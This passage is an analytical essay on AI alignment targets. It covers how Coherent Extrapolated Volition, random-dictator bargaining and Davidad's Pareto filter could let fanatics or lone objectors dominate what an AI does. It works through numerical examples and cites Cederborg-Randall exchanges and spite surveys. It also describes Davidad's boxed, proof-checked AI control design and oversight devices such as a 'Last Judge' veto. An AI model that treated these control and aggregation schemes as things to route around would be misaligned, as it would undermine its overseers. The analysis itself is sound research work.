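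Yudkowsky's calculation shows the most that the ordinary delegates would be willing to give up. The amount they actually give up depends on how the parliament shares the gains from a deal, which neither Bostrom nor Newberry and Ord specify. Suppose it uses the Nash bargaining solution, with one factor for each person, and that a fanatic values hell for everyone else at 1, control of all the world's resources at 0.5, and the ordinary people's ideal future at 0. If the fanatics get a fraction x of the resources, each fanatic's utility is x/2 and each ordinary person's is 1 − x.

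| Value of hell to a victim | Value of the lottery to an ordinary person | Most that ordinary people would give up | Fanatics' share in the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% of resources | 2% |
| −100 | −0.01 | everything | 3% |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | everything, and accept some harm | 12% |
| −10,000 | −99.01 | everything, and accept severe harm | everything |

With Yudkowsky's numbers, the Nash solution gives the fanatics only 3% of the resources, though this is still three times their share of the population. They get everything only if the lottery is worth about −97 or less to ordinary people. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's insect example, a theory with 1% credence could determine the outcome at close to the same level, because in both cases the fallback is so bad that a future worth 0 is almost as large a gain as one worth 1.

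Sharing the gains differently can make the problem much smaller, but the fanatics still get more as the harm they want gets worse, limited only by how bad an outcome the AI could create.

The ordinary delegates also make these concessions to avoid a lottery that never takes place. Fanatics with 1% of the ballots would always lose the count if the other 99% voted together. The delegates give in only because the procedure makes them believe that a single ballot might decide the outcome. Although Bostrom's trick prevents an unlucky draw, people are still subject to the deals their delegates make out of fear of one.

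### Would there be enough fanatics to matter?

People who sincerely want everyone else to suffer may be extremely rare. If they make up a fraction p of the population, an ordinary delegate would give up everything once hell is more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as the ideal future is good. That threshold is 99 if they are 1% of the population and 999,999 if they are one person in a million.

The ratio is much lower in small groups. A reader of Cederborg's 2023 post gave an example with five people, some cake and one sadist who likes spanking. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as a share of the cake is good, the other four would rather let the sadist have all the cake than risk the random dictator lottery.

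Whether rarity solves the problem depends on how bad the worst outcome can be. If the worst outcome is never more than 100 times as bad as the ideal future is good, a one-in-a-million group can demand at most about 0.0001 from each ordinary person, which hardly matters. Cederborg's argument needs a much larger ratio, and he thinks a sufficiently clever AI could always devise an outcome far worse than the lesser punishment.

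Measuring everyone's utility on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't help on its own. If hell is 0 and the ideal future is 1, Yudkowsky's numbers put the outcome worth nothing at 100/101, or about 0.9901. The lottery is worth 0.99, so the ordinary delegates still prefer the outcome worth nothing. It would help if people considered the worst outcomes not so much worse than nothing. Perhaps they do, but the choice of scale doesn't change what they prefer.

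### Would extrapolation change them?

CEV uses people's extrapolated wishes, and fanatics might not remain fanatics if they knew more and thought for longer. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Extrapolated Fred would be horrified by the plan to kill Steve, so the AI doesn't count it among Fred's wishes.

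This works because Fred already disapproves of hatred. Cederborg's fanatics believe that punishing heretics is morally right. If they became more like the people they wish they were, they might want to punish heretics even more. Learning that their religion is false could change their minds, but someone could also want others to suffer for reasons that don't depend on a factual mistake.

Yudkowsky also argued that hatred tends to cancel out while love adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted good things for everyone. This argument is plausible if the AI adds up everybody's wishes, but it fails under the lottery. If two groups each want the other to suffer, each has some chance of winning, so each has to make concessions to the other. A bystander whom both groups hate has to make concessions to both.

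Extrapolation would also have to work on almost everyone. If it changed the minds of 99 out of every 100 fanatics, Yudkowsky's 1% would shrink to 0.01%. The remaining fanatics could still demand everything if hell were more than 9,999 times as bad as the ideal future is good, and they would be the people who still wanted to hurt others after every argument against it. Nobody knows how many such people there would be, and Cederborg avoids the question by assuming that each delegate represents someone's extrapolated wishes perfectly.

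### Could happiness be as intense as suffering?

Yudkowsky's example depends on what he calls "negative skew": the same resources can harm a person much more than they can benefit them. This may be true of humans today, but a superintelligent AI might be able to create happiness as intense as the worst suffering. If hell were worth −1 and the ideal future +1, the lottery would be worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the 1% could demand at most 0.02 from each ordinary person.

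That would remove most of the danger, but wanting to hurt people would still double what the 1% could demand. If they wanted a future that was merely worthless to everyone else, they could demand only 0.01.

Equally intense feelings also probably wouldn't make people's preferences symmetric. The delegates represent what people want, so the relevant test is which gambles a person would accept. Someone with symmetric preferences would take a lottery with a 51% chance of the best possible future and a 49% chance of the worst torture over an outcome worth nothing. Many people would refuse this however good the best future was, and some wouldn't want the AI to alter their minds so that they could feel more happiness. But the reply doesn't need full symmetry. To stop 1% of the population from being able to demand everything, ordinary people only need to accept the gamble when the chance of torture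 is 1%, which requires the torture to be less than 99 times as bad as the best future is good.

### Could the AI exclude them?

Arbital describes a procedure for excluding people, although for a different problem, which is that 90% of humanity might turn out to be selfish enough to want a world where they can own artificial minds and hurt them. The AI works out everyone's CEV, then asks the extrapolated contributors to the AI project to accept or reject it. If they reject it, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down. The entry argues that the people left out have no good grounds for complaint, because if it's fine to act without regard for others, then it's fine to exclude them.

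This would probably remove someone who simply enjoys cruelty. A fanatic who wants to torture heretics to save their souls is a harder case, because he might count as caring about their welfare. Excluding people also doesn't change the bargaining rule, which Cederborg points out gives the greatest advantage to whichever group wants to inflict the most serious harm. If the AI excluded that group, the advantage would pass to the next most hostile one.

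In 2004, Yudkowsky strongly disliked the idea of giving more weight to wiser and kinder people. He said that programmers who wrote their own definitions of wisdom and kindness into the AI would be "taking over the world by proxy", and asked readers to imagine al-Qaeda programmers doing the same. A rule against torturing everyone is much less controversial than a general test of kindness, but the programmers would still have to write the rule and decide who breaks it.

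Cederborg proposes excluding preferences instead of people. In his modified PCEV, the AI ignores any preference about Steve unless it shows concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. The same rule protects everyone else, including the fanatics, who keep their votes on other matters. They could no longer threaten anyone with the maximum punishment, so nobody would have to agree to the lesser one. This addresses the source of the problem better than removing fanatics one group at a time. The fanatic who wants to save souls could still cause trouble, though Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of "concern" would exclude his preferences.

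### Majority rule without the lottery

Yudkowsky's conclusion allows bargaining from another fallback, or restricting the lottery to Pareto improvements. A simpler change is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes will win. A tiny group of fanatics would then have no power over a united majority, but the majority would no longer have any reason to compromise.

Cederborg uses the Condorcet criterion to show what this could lead to. The criterion, a standard requirement in voting theory, says that an option must win if it would beat every other option in a head-to-head vote. Suppose that 51% of people agree about everything, and would mildly like the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Their favourite option beats any alternative by 51% to 49%, so every rule that meets the criterion selects it. A head-to-head vote only counts how many people prefer each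 option, so it makes no difference that the minority care far more than the majority. Scott Garrabrant's version of the criterion, which lets people vote on lotteries between outcomes, gives the same result.

The Condorcet criterion seems reasonable in ordinary elections, where voters choose politicians whose powers are limited by a constitution. A narrow majority with only a slight preference for persecuting the minority wouldn't risk a civil war to do it. If a sufficiently powerful AI carried out the persecution, the majority would face no such risk.

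The lottery does restore some risk. Suppose that each member of the majority gets 1 from having all the world's resources and another 0.01 from the persecution, which is worth −100 to each victim. If the minority won the draw, they would take all the resources and leave the majority with 0. The lottery is then worth about 0.52 to a member of the majority, who would give up the persecution for a guaranteed share of the resources worth more than that. Cederborg says the majority would back down instantly.

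They would probably demand a lot in return, however. The lottery is worth about −50.5 to a member of the minority, so the minority would agree to almost anything that spared them. With these numbers, and with utility proportional to resources, the Nash solution gives the majority everything and leaves the minority with 0. That is far better than torture, but the majority have still gained from a cruel wish they hardly cared about. The lottery both protects minorities and gives fanatics an advantage because people make concessions to avoid what others would do if they won.

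Yudkowsky accepted in 2004 that CEV might let 80% of humanity disenfranchise the other 20%. When a reader objected that some rights shouldn't depend on a majority, he replied that the AI could learn about such rights only from people. A programmer who wrote a list of rights into the AI would be deciding for everyone, and he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong himself. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", someone who could veto the predicted outcome after looking at it but couldn't change the AI's plans, which would leave the minority dependent on one person's judgement.

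Adding up everyone's utilities also avoids the need for a fallback, and unlike a head-to-head vote, it accounts for how much people care. But the AI must first convert the utilities to a common unit. One method rescales them so that each person's utilities have the same variance across the available options. Cederborg objects that this gives enormous power to anyone with very narrow preferences. His example is Bob, who wants one exact successor AI and considers every other option equally bad.

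Suppose there are n options, and Bob gives his favourite a score of 1 and the rest 0. The standard deviation of his scores is about 1/√n, so rescaling it to 1 puts his favourite about √n ahead of everything else. An ordinary person might give half the options 1 and the other half 0. The standard deviation of those scores is 1/2, so after rescaling, the good options are only 2 ahead of the bad ones. Bob can therefore outvote about √n/2 ordinary people. With 10^21 options, that is about 16 billion people, nearly twice the world's population. An AI choosing among all possible successors would have far more options than that, so Bob's favourite would win even if everyone else thought it was the worst possible choice.

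## A world without superintelligence as the baseline

To deal with the problem of fanatics, Davidad keeps the lottery but lets the winner choose only among Pareto improvements on a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A fanatic who won therefore couldn't have everyone else tortured.

The original version, in *A list of core AI safety problems*, had the lottery without this limit. Davidad proposes keeping a superintelligent AI in a sealed computing environment and using it only to plan limited tasks, such as preventing a catastrophe or supplying clean water. Nobody would carry out a plan until software had checked a proof that the plan met a written specification. Engineers, governments and other stakeholders would each submit their own goals and their own model of the world, and the AI would look for the Nash bargaining solution with a random dictator as the fallback.

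Davidad gives little argument for the moral duty to make everyone better off, citing only "moral philosophy?". The practical reason is stronger. Davidad thinks that protecting the world from unsafe AI will require dangerous AI capabilities, so countries will have to negotiate an agreement on what the AI is for. Anyone who expects to lose from the plan has a reason to obstruct it or to lie about what they want.

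In a comment under the list, Cederborg objected that a few fanatics could dominate such a negotiation. Davidad replied in May 2024 that the dictator doesn't dictate everything, only which Pareto improvement the AI carries out, with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. The reply is two sentences long and leaves several details open, but the procedure seems to be this:

1. The AI discards every option that would leave anyone worse off than in a world without superintelligence.
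2. Each party names its favourite among the remaining options. A lottery that gives every party the same chance of getting its favourite is the fallback point.
3. The AI carries out the eligible option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that lottery.

### The procedure with ten units to divide

Suppose a world without superintelligence is worth (4, 0) to the two people who can divide ten units of utility in any way. If the first person wins the draw, she picks (10, 0). If the second person wins, he can't take everything, because that would leave her below 4, so he picks (4, 6). With equal chances, the lottery is worth (7, 3). No split gives both people more, so (7, 3) is also the outcome of the bargain. Without the filter, the dictators would pick (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the result would be (5, 5).

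Nash bargaining directly from (4, 0) also gives (7, 3), so the lottery makes no difference here. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* explains why. A solution satisfies midpoint domination if it gives each person at least the average of their best and worst payoffs. Here those averages are 7 and 3, which together use up all ten units. The same happens whenever the possible outcomes form a triangle whose corners are the fallback point and each person's best outcome. Every solution that meets a few standard conditions then picks the midpoint between the two best outcomes.

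The lottery does matter when the trade-off between the two people is curved. In the earlier pie example, with utilities of x and √(1 − x), Nash bargaining gave the first person two thirds of the pie. If neither person would have any pie without the AI, either one would take all of it as dictator under Davidad's procedure, so the lottery is worth 1/2 to each. Bargaining from there gives the first person about 63%, so the lottery helps the second person a little.

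de Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, proves that Nash's solution is the only one that combines midpoint domination with a property called disagreement point convexity. This property means that moving the fallback part of the way towards the solution leaves the solution unchanged. In the pie example, the lottery doesn't lie on the line from the baseline to Nash's solution, which is why adding it can change the result.

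However, the lottery isn't needed to give everyone a fair chance. In *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, Rachmilevitch (2014) notes that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both at least as good for each person as a random dictator is before the draw. Under either solution, two people who bargained directly from the world without superintelligence would each get at least what they could expect from the filtered lottery.

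Economists have studied dictators with limited powers before. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* builds a theory of bargaining on a randomly chosen dictator who must leave the other players willing to take part. In Davidad's version, people count as willing if they are no worse off than they would be without superintelligence.

### What the filter prevents

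Yudkowsky's example of the 1% who would create a hell for everyone else shows how much the filter could achieve. Suppose that a world without superintelligence is worth 0 to everybody. A fanatic who wins the draw can no longer choose hell. The worst he can do to other people is to keep all the resources for himself, which leaves them at 0. An ordinary person now values the lottery at

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

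instead of −0.01. With the same utilities for the fanatics as before, the bargain gives them 1% of the resources. This is exactly their share of the population, and it stays the same however terrible a hell they would like to create. Without the filter they got 3%, and a worse hell would have got them more.

The filter also removes the advantage Ben got from his cruelty to Ann. If the baseline is doing nothing, he can't choose option a4, which is worth −50 to her. He then gets 7 whether or not he would enjoy her suffering, whereas in the unfiltered lottery he got 10 if he would enjoy it.

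But this result assumes that the filter tests each possible outcome of a plan. A plan with a 1/6 chance of a4 and a 5/6 chance of the cash transfers is worth 0 to Ann on average, so it would pass a test of expected utility, and Ben would like it slightly better than the cash transfers alone. Testing every possible outcome would block this plan, but any real plan has some chance of leaving somebody worse off, so a test that strict might block every plan. Davidad doesn't specify which test the AI should use.

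### Gregg and Jeff

Cederborg accepted that the clarification prevented the AI from torturing heretics, but replied that it also prevented the AI from doing anything else. Some people regard punishing heretics as a moral duty and would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished. An AI that spares the heretics is therefore not a Pareto improvement, because it makes the world worse for these people, and neither is an AI that punishes the heretics, because it makes the world worse for them.

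His example is Gregg and Jeff, who are both deeply committed to hurting heretics but disagree about who is one. Everyone is a heretic to at least one of them, so anything that improves someone's life makes the world worse for Gregg or Jeff, and neither would tolerate that in exchange for any amount of influence over the future. Two such people among billions are enough to rule out every Pareto improvement. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes that the proposal is incoherent, because anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, would make things worse for someone in a large group.

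Under the unfiltered lottery, rarity limited what fanatics could demand, but a veto is just as powerful when only one person has it.

### Paying a fanatic with cake

The fanatics might agree if the AI gave them enough of something else. Martin Randall, whose side of a long exchange with Cederborg is collected in *All of Martin Randall's Comments + Replies*, made this point with an example about cake. Nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each. One button makes a new cake and works twenty times. Another button causes torture and works many times. Their utilities are

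heretic = cake received − torture suffered

fanatic = cake received + torture of heretics − cake given to heretics

If the fanatic gets eleven of the new cakes and each heretic gets one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off. Randall admitted that this wasn't especially fair, but thought it better than what the unfiltered lottery would produce.

Davidad's procedure leads to exactly this division, although Randall didn't derive it that way. If the fanatic wins the draw, he takes all twenty cakes. If a heretic wins, she takes ten and has to give the other ten to the fanatic, who would otherwise be worse off than without the AI. The fanatic therefore expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 cakes, and each heretic expects 0.1 × 10 = 1. No other option is better for everyone, so this is also the outcome of the bargain.

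If the fanatic cared only about his own cake, all ten people would get two cakes each. His spite gets him nine more and leaves each heretic with one fewer. The filter has prevented torture, but people still gain by resenting others or pretending to. Cederborg expected something worse. He thought that if the AI counted only a group small enough for Pareto improvements to exist, the members who could only just be bribed would dominate the outcome, and they would mostly demand a say in how other people live.

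The example also depends on there being only one fanatic. Suppose one of the heretics becomes a fanatic too, and each fanatic counts everyone else as a heretic, including the other fanatic. Each fanatic then needs at least as many new cakes as everyone else put together. The AI can satisfy both only by giving each of them half of the new cakes, which leaves both exactly as well off as before and everyone else with none. Torture doesn't help, because the victims would need an equal amount of cake to make up for it. So no Pareto improvement exists, even though both fanatics would accept a bribe.

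Milder spite has the same effect if more people share it. Suppose each fanatic minds other people's cake only a thousandth as much as he values his own. He then needs 1/1,001 of all the new cake to be no worse off. A thousand such fanatics would need 99.9% of it, and 1,001 would need all of it, so nobody could gain anything. This assumes that a fanatic's resentment keeps growing in proportion to what everyone else gets. If it levelled off, a superintelligent AI could probably produce enough to satisfy them all.

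Randall claimed that Pareto improvements exist as long as the possible gains outweigh people's desire to make each other worse off. He pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. But a Pareto improvement needs everybody's consent, not just that of the people making a trade. Spite may also be fairly common. In survey figures Randall quoted later in the discussion, over 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch to make sure someone they disliked got two.

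### Bob's refusal

Cederborg replied by describing someone who would refuse any bribe. Bob takes morality very seriously and believes that a mind as powerful as a superintelligent AI has a duty to punish heretics. He thinks an AI that doesn't punish them is unethical, and that a world whose fate depends on an unethical AI is worse than a world with no AI, however much he personally gets. If at least one heretic strongly objects to being punished, there are no Pareto improvements.

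Randall doubted that Bob would still think this after extrapolation. Heretics already go unpunished today, so Randall questioned why Bob would object to an AI that left them unpunished. Bob also wouldn't object to the same AI in a world without heretics, which suggested to Randall that Bob didn't care about the AI itself. Randall added that "heresy" might mean nothing to people who knew the truth about the universe.

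Cederborg answered that heretics go unpunished in both worlds, but only one world has an unethical AI in charge, which Bob cares about for its own sake. The parts of Bob's morality are also quite ordinary. Many people would condemn a man who saw a serious crime and didn't call the police, even though calling was safe, and many people care who holds power as well as what they do with it. Cederborg accepted that some fanatics would change their minds after learning more, and that others would give up their principles for something as small as a nice cake, but the argument requires only one fanatic who would do neither.

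Randall then put the chance that people like Bob would rule out every Pareto improvement at about 20%. He thought there was a 50% chance that the AI could get around Bob's objection. For example, it could create a successor that had no duty to punish anyone because it was unable to, or it could create many human-level AIs that each improved the world without deciding its fate. He was also 80% confident that the extrapolated delegates would find an ingenious solution.

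Cederborg rejected both ideas. In Bob's view, deliberately building a successor that can't punish heretics is no better than refusing to punish them, and an AI that fills the world with human-level AIs has decided the world's fate. The delegates can negotiate only over options that have already passed the filter. If they could add their own options, the fanatics' delegates could too, and the heretics would lose their protection.

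Randall eventually called the argument "100% correct". Once he understood that the baseline was a world with no superintelligence, he saw that Bob would object even if the AI made a single cake or did nothing, so no option is a Pareto improvement on that baseline. He expected the AI to do nothing in that case, which wouldn't satisfy even Bob, because the AI would still exist.

Strictly speaking, the rule doesn't allow the AI to do nothing, because that option also fails the test. People can choose the baseline by not building the AI, but once it is built the baseline is no longer available, and anything the AI does breaks the rule. The dictators then have no eligible options to choose from, so there is no fallback point and no bargain.

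### Counting fewer people

The AI could avoid some vetoes by counting fewer people, but the filter wouldn't protect anyone the AI left out. Cederborg imagines an AI that counts only two people. One is Bob, who in this version considers half of humanity heretics and requires the AI to punish them. The other is Dave, an altruist who wants people's lives to be as good as possible. A plan can satisfy both by making life much worse for the heretics and much better for everyone else.

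How badly the heretics fare depends on how bad the world would be without superintelligence. Suppose that Dave cares about the average quality of life and that the AI can raise the lives of non-heretics to 10. If the average would be 6 without superintelligence, Dave will veto any plan that puts the heretics below 2. If it would be 1, he will accept a plan that puts them at −8, and if it would be −5, he will accept −20. Each one-point drop in the baseline lets the AI make the heretics' lives two points worse, even though Dave wishes them no harm.

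Davidad's plan might face this problem in practice. If the stakeholders were the world's governments, there would be around two hundred vetoes instead of eight billion, and Bob would probably not have one. But a persecuted minority would have no veto either, unless its government took its side. Davidad says the duty is to "all citizens", which suggests that every person should count separately.

### How much the argument assumes

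Cederborg's argument doesn't depend on the hatred in his examples. A single person who believes that humans should never live under a superintelligent AI, even a kind one, would veto every option. Bob would accept an AI that punished heretics, so blocking every option in his case also takes a heretic who objects to that AI. People who oppose superintelligence on principle are much easier to find than fanatics like Bob, though many of these opponents might accept an AI that cured all diseases.

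The objector also doesn't need an infinitely strong preference. Randall argued that Bob couldn't have one, because he would let an idle AI exist in return for enough torture of heretics. That is probably true, but the heretics would veto the torture. Suppose living under an unethical AI lowers Bob's utility by 10 units, and everything else the AI could offer him without hurting anyone would raise it by at most 9. He would still refuse, even though both numbers are finite.

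The argument depends on at least one such person keeping this view after extrapolation. Suppose each of eight billion people has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of ending up like Bob. We would then expect eight Bobs, and the chance of having none is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. To leave no Bobs, extrapolation would have to change everyone's mind for the same reason, for example because they all discovered the same moral truth. Cederborg doubts this would work, since Bob could learn that his values conflicted with the correct morality and still keep them. Davidad's plan as written doesn't include extrapolation, so people's present convictions would count.

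Bob's objection is weaker if the AI's role is limited. He objects to an unethical AI deciding the fate of the world, and an AI that only drew up plans for clean water might not do that. But Davidad also wants the system to prevent catastrophes, and if it kept everyone else from building dangerous AI, Bob could reasonably say that it was deciding the world's fate. Someone who rejects superintelligence altogether would veto even an AI that only drew up plans for clean water.

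The filter could also be less strict. In 2023 Davidad asked only for plans "as close as possible" to fair Pareto improvements, a standard that a single objector couldn't make impossible to meet. But the AI would then need a way to measure closeness, such as deciding whether a plan that slightly upsets a thousand people is closer than one that ruins a single life. That means weighing some people's losses against others', which the Pareto rule was supposed to avoid. Cederborg also warns that if designers loosen the rule until some options pass, people like Bob will dominate the result, as they do under the unfiltered lottery.

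Randall preferred to keep the filter and change the baseline. Bob's veto works because the baseline is a world with no AI, while the AI exists in every option it can choose. Randall therefore suggested comparing each option with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing.

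## An AI that exists but does nothing, and limits on who may veto what

Randall's suggestion has an ancestor in CEV itself. Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, a CEV-based AI is supposed to leave the matter alone.

### CEV's default of inaction

Arbital illustrates the default with a case in which nearly everyone, after extrapolation, might agree that they don't want an AI to turn them into paperclips, but might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then protect people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. If people's wishes seemed to conflict about everything, the programmers would probably have chosen a bad extrapolation method, since it is hard to believe that nothing could help a large group of people.

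In 2004, Yudkowsky gave no number for how much agreement the AI needs before it acts, but he described what should raise or lower the threshold. Agreement is stronger when more people share a wish, when they feel strongly about it, and when the AI can predict it reliably. Opposition weakens agreement, and he wanted it to be easier to oppose a wish than to build support for one. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to make something specific happen.

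Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but it might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

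Nobody has a veto under these rules. One person who objects to a clean water project slightly weakens the agreement, but could stop the project under the Pareto rule. The default also applies to one question at a time, so the AI can still act on other questions during a deadlock over toppings. The drawbacks are that the AI may act against a minority's wishes and that somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough.

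Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days and partly withdrew the rules in the same paper. He worried that such a high bar would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. If every decision requires compromise, so does the decision to drop that requirement. He therefore wanted the AI's starting rules to be open to a complete rewrite if agreement was strong enough. The same worry applies to any rule that defaults to inaction, because inaction preserves whatever is already in place, including the designers' mistakes.

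### Comparing each option with an idle AI

Randall proposed the idle-AI baseline to remove Bob's veto. Building the AI may have been a moral mistake, but nobody can undo it by the time the AI is choosing what to do, so Randall thought only the effects on the future should count. Inaction is also a common baseline in research on penalising AI systems for side effects.

An option no longer fails merely because an AI exists in it, since the same AI exists in the baseline. Doing nothing is the baseline, so it is always eligible and the delegates always have at least one option to vote for. Randall added that Bob would have to consider what would happen if the AI stayed idle, since its creators or some other group would probably try something else.

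Bob's earlier example illustrates the change. He loses 10 units of utility from an unethical AI and can gain at most 9 in return.

| | No superintelligence | Idle AI | AI that helps people and punishes nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0 | −10 | −1 |
| Bob2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Bob considers even an idle AI unethical because it fails to punish heretics. He is therefore already at −10 in the new baseline. An AI that helps people is 9 units better for him, so he loses his veto even though his views haven't changed.

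Cederborg replied with Bob2, who shares Bob's morality but thinks something must act to be a person. Bob2 therefore doesn't consider an unethical AI to be in charge until the AI acts, which takes him from 0 to −1. A single Bob2 rules out every Pareto improvement, so the AI would have to stay idle.

Cederborg considers this a difference in values, so Bob and Bob2 wouldn't come to agree by learning more facts. Randall found Bob2 much less convincing than Bob, and thought the new baseline was better even if it hadn't solved the problem. But people who oppose superintelligence on principle could have the same utilities as Bob2, because only an active AI might govern anyone. The idle-AI baseline only removes objections to the AI's existence, and many of these opponents are surely more worried about what the AI would do.

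How well this baseline protects people also depends on what happens while the AI is idle. If the world would stay much as it is today, people are about as well protected as under the no-superintelligence baseline. If someone else would soon build an AI that kills everyone, almost any plan beats the baseline, including plans that leave most people far worse off than they are now.

Lowering the baseline does not guarantee that a Pareto improvement exists. Cederborg tested this with a deliberately terrible baseline, in which the AI makes everyone feel as if they are on fire for as long as it can. Nearly everyone would welcome almost any change, but Gregg or Jeff would still veto relief for anybody, so there is no Pareto improvement. Both men would have to keep objecting while they felt the burning too, and Cederborg accepts that such people would be much rarer than Bob or Bob2.

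The eligible set always contains the baseline, so it isn't empty in this case, but the baseline here is one in which the AI is allowed to go on burning everyone. Guaranteeing that the baseline is eligible is therefore useful only if the baseline is tolerable.

### When more options don't help

Randall's instinct was that an AI with septillions of stars within reach would have many Pareto improvements to choose from, as long as people's demands weren't pathological. A rough calculation supports him if people's objections are independent of each other. Suppose each of eight billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of vetoing any given plan. The chance that a plan gets past all of them is

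(1 − 10^(−6))^(8 × 10^9) ≈ 10^(−3,474)

This is tiny, but a document of a few thousand words could describe more than 10^3,474 plans, so we expect some to pass.

The calculation fails when people's demands contradict each other. If one person demands X and another refuses X, no plan is acceptable to both, however many plans there are, and a cleverer AI could not find one. Cederborg thinks such conflicts are likely because people care who is in charge. Someone may insist that whoever rules the world must hold certain values, even if this would make no difference to their own life.

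More resources help with people who accept compensation, but not with someone like Bob, who would accept none, or with someone who would accept only something that another person refuses to give.

Economists talk about Pareto improvements without running into this problem. Cederborg argues that this is because they leave certain people out without ever deciding to. In his example, an economist named Erik calls his new policy a Pareto improvement. If somebody pointed out that the policy would benefit heretics, and that some people want heretics to burn in hell, Erik would probably say that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy such people. His assumption does no harm in a political debate, because those people have no veto there. But an AI that followed the Pareto rule would give each of them a veto, unless its designers explicitly decided otherwise.

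### Ignoring the wish that others suffer

Randall then proposed limiting what people may veto. He called Gregg and Jeff "utility inverters". An inverter who knows that Dave hates the cold wants him in a cold room, but would want him in a hot room if Dave came to hate the heat instead.

One of Randall's proposals applies to the filter, where the AI would ignore the objection that a plan makes Dave happier but still count the objection that his knuckle-cracking makes other people unhappy. The other applies to extrapolation, where delegates could want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles but couldn't want him to suffer. Randall called this second scheme Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition. If Gregg merely enjoyed the sight of burning heretics, the AI could show him simulated ones.

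Either rule would let the AI do things that make some people worse off by their own preferences. Cederborg pointed out that the filter would then no longer test for Pareto improvements.

As evidence that such preferences are common, Randall cited the survey figure about taking a punch and another about going to hell. Both come from *What is malevolence?*, an essay about traits such as sadism and spite. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered the 16-item questionnaire, which Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig developed in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*.

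| Statement | Agreed | Strongly agreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | 10.3% | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked received two | 13.4% | 7.7% | 21.1% |

The statement about punches is older than this questionnaire, and Washington State University's *10 Scientific Facts About Spite* traces it to a 17-item test from 2014. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues built that test from 31 candidate statements, which they tried on 946 students before checking the results on 297 other adults.

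The percentages aren't weighted to match each country's population. *What is malevolence?* allows that perhaps 4% of the respondents weren't sincere about the first statement, but argues that people have more reason to hide such wishes than to invent them. Wanting to hurt "some people" or "someone I did not like" is also very different from wanting to punish every heretic, and the figures describe people as they are now, before any extrapolation. They are better evidence that mild spite is common than that anyone would refuse every bribe.

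Mild spite can still cause strange results. Someone who would take one punch so that an enemy gets two must weigh the enemy's loss at least half as heavily as an equal loss of their own. Suppose everyone has three enemies, weighs each enemy's loss at exactly half, and resents an enemy's gains as much as they enjoy an enemy's losses. If the AI gives everyone a cake worth 1, each person gains 1 and loses 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the cakes are not a Pareto improvement. If it punches everyone instead, each person loses 1 and gains 1.5, so punching everyone is a Pareto improvement.

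Nearly four fifths of the respondents didn't agree with the statement about punches, so the example doesn't match the real world. But it gives another reason to ignore hostile preferences, because they can make the rule allow harm as well as block help.

### Objections that survive the exclusion

Ignoring people's wishes that others suffer doesn't remove Bob2's objection, because he objects to having an unethical AI in charge. Deceiving him wouldn't help either, because he cares about what is true, not just what he believes.

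Cederborg's next example is George, who feels that it would be "sort of nice" if all heretics underwent some specific treatment. He would want the same treatment for them even if they liked it, so he isn't inverting anyone's preferences. He could ask for something terrible without mentioning suffering, for instance by asking the AI to put heretics in whatever situation would cause George himself the most regret. His delegate would keep this wish under Randall's scheme, and could still use it to extract concessions if the fallback were a random dictator.

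In 2004, Yudkowsky considered a similar scheme in which the AI extrapolates people's compassion without their hatred. He reasoned that the programmers' belief that compassion is better than hatred came from human minds, so he preferred to let the extrapolation find it there, as part of people's wish to be better. His approach gives the programmers less power over the result, but it doesn't protect anyone from a fanatic who approves of his own hatred.

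Cederborg also opposes designing the extrapolation to make people like Bob harmless, because the same method would apply to everyone else and might change them in unforeseen ways. Using different methods for different groups would be no better.

Some conflicts involve neither hostility nor any preference about another person. Cederborg imagines Intef and Ahmose, who follow different versions of ancient Egyptian religion. Builders used the stones of a destroyed Middle Kingdom temple for a New Kingdom temple, which was later destroyed too. Intef believes anyone with enough power has a duty to rebuild the older temple from the stones, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Either demand would be easy to meet alone, and very few other people would mind. But if both men would rather have no AI in charge than one that neglects its duty, no option satisfies them both.

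Cederborg then makes the exclusions much broader. The AI ignores all preferences about itself or any human, as well as any that are hateful, dangerous or unreasonable. It compares its options with staying idle, in which case someone else eventually launches an AI that destroys the stones and kills everyone. Intef and Ahmose would both consider this an accident, like a natural disaster. If the right temple isn't going to be rebuilt, each would rather lose the stones by accident than have a capable AI choose to do something else with them. Whatever the AI might do instead, at least one of them prefers the accident, so it stays idle and everyone dies.

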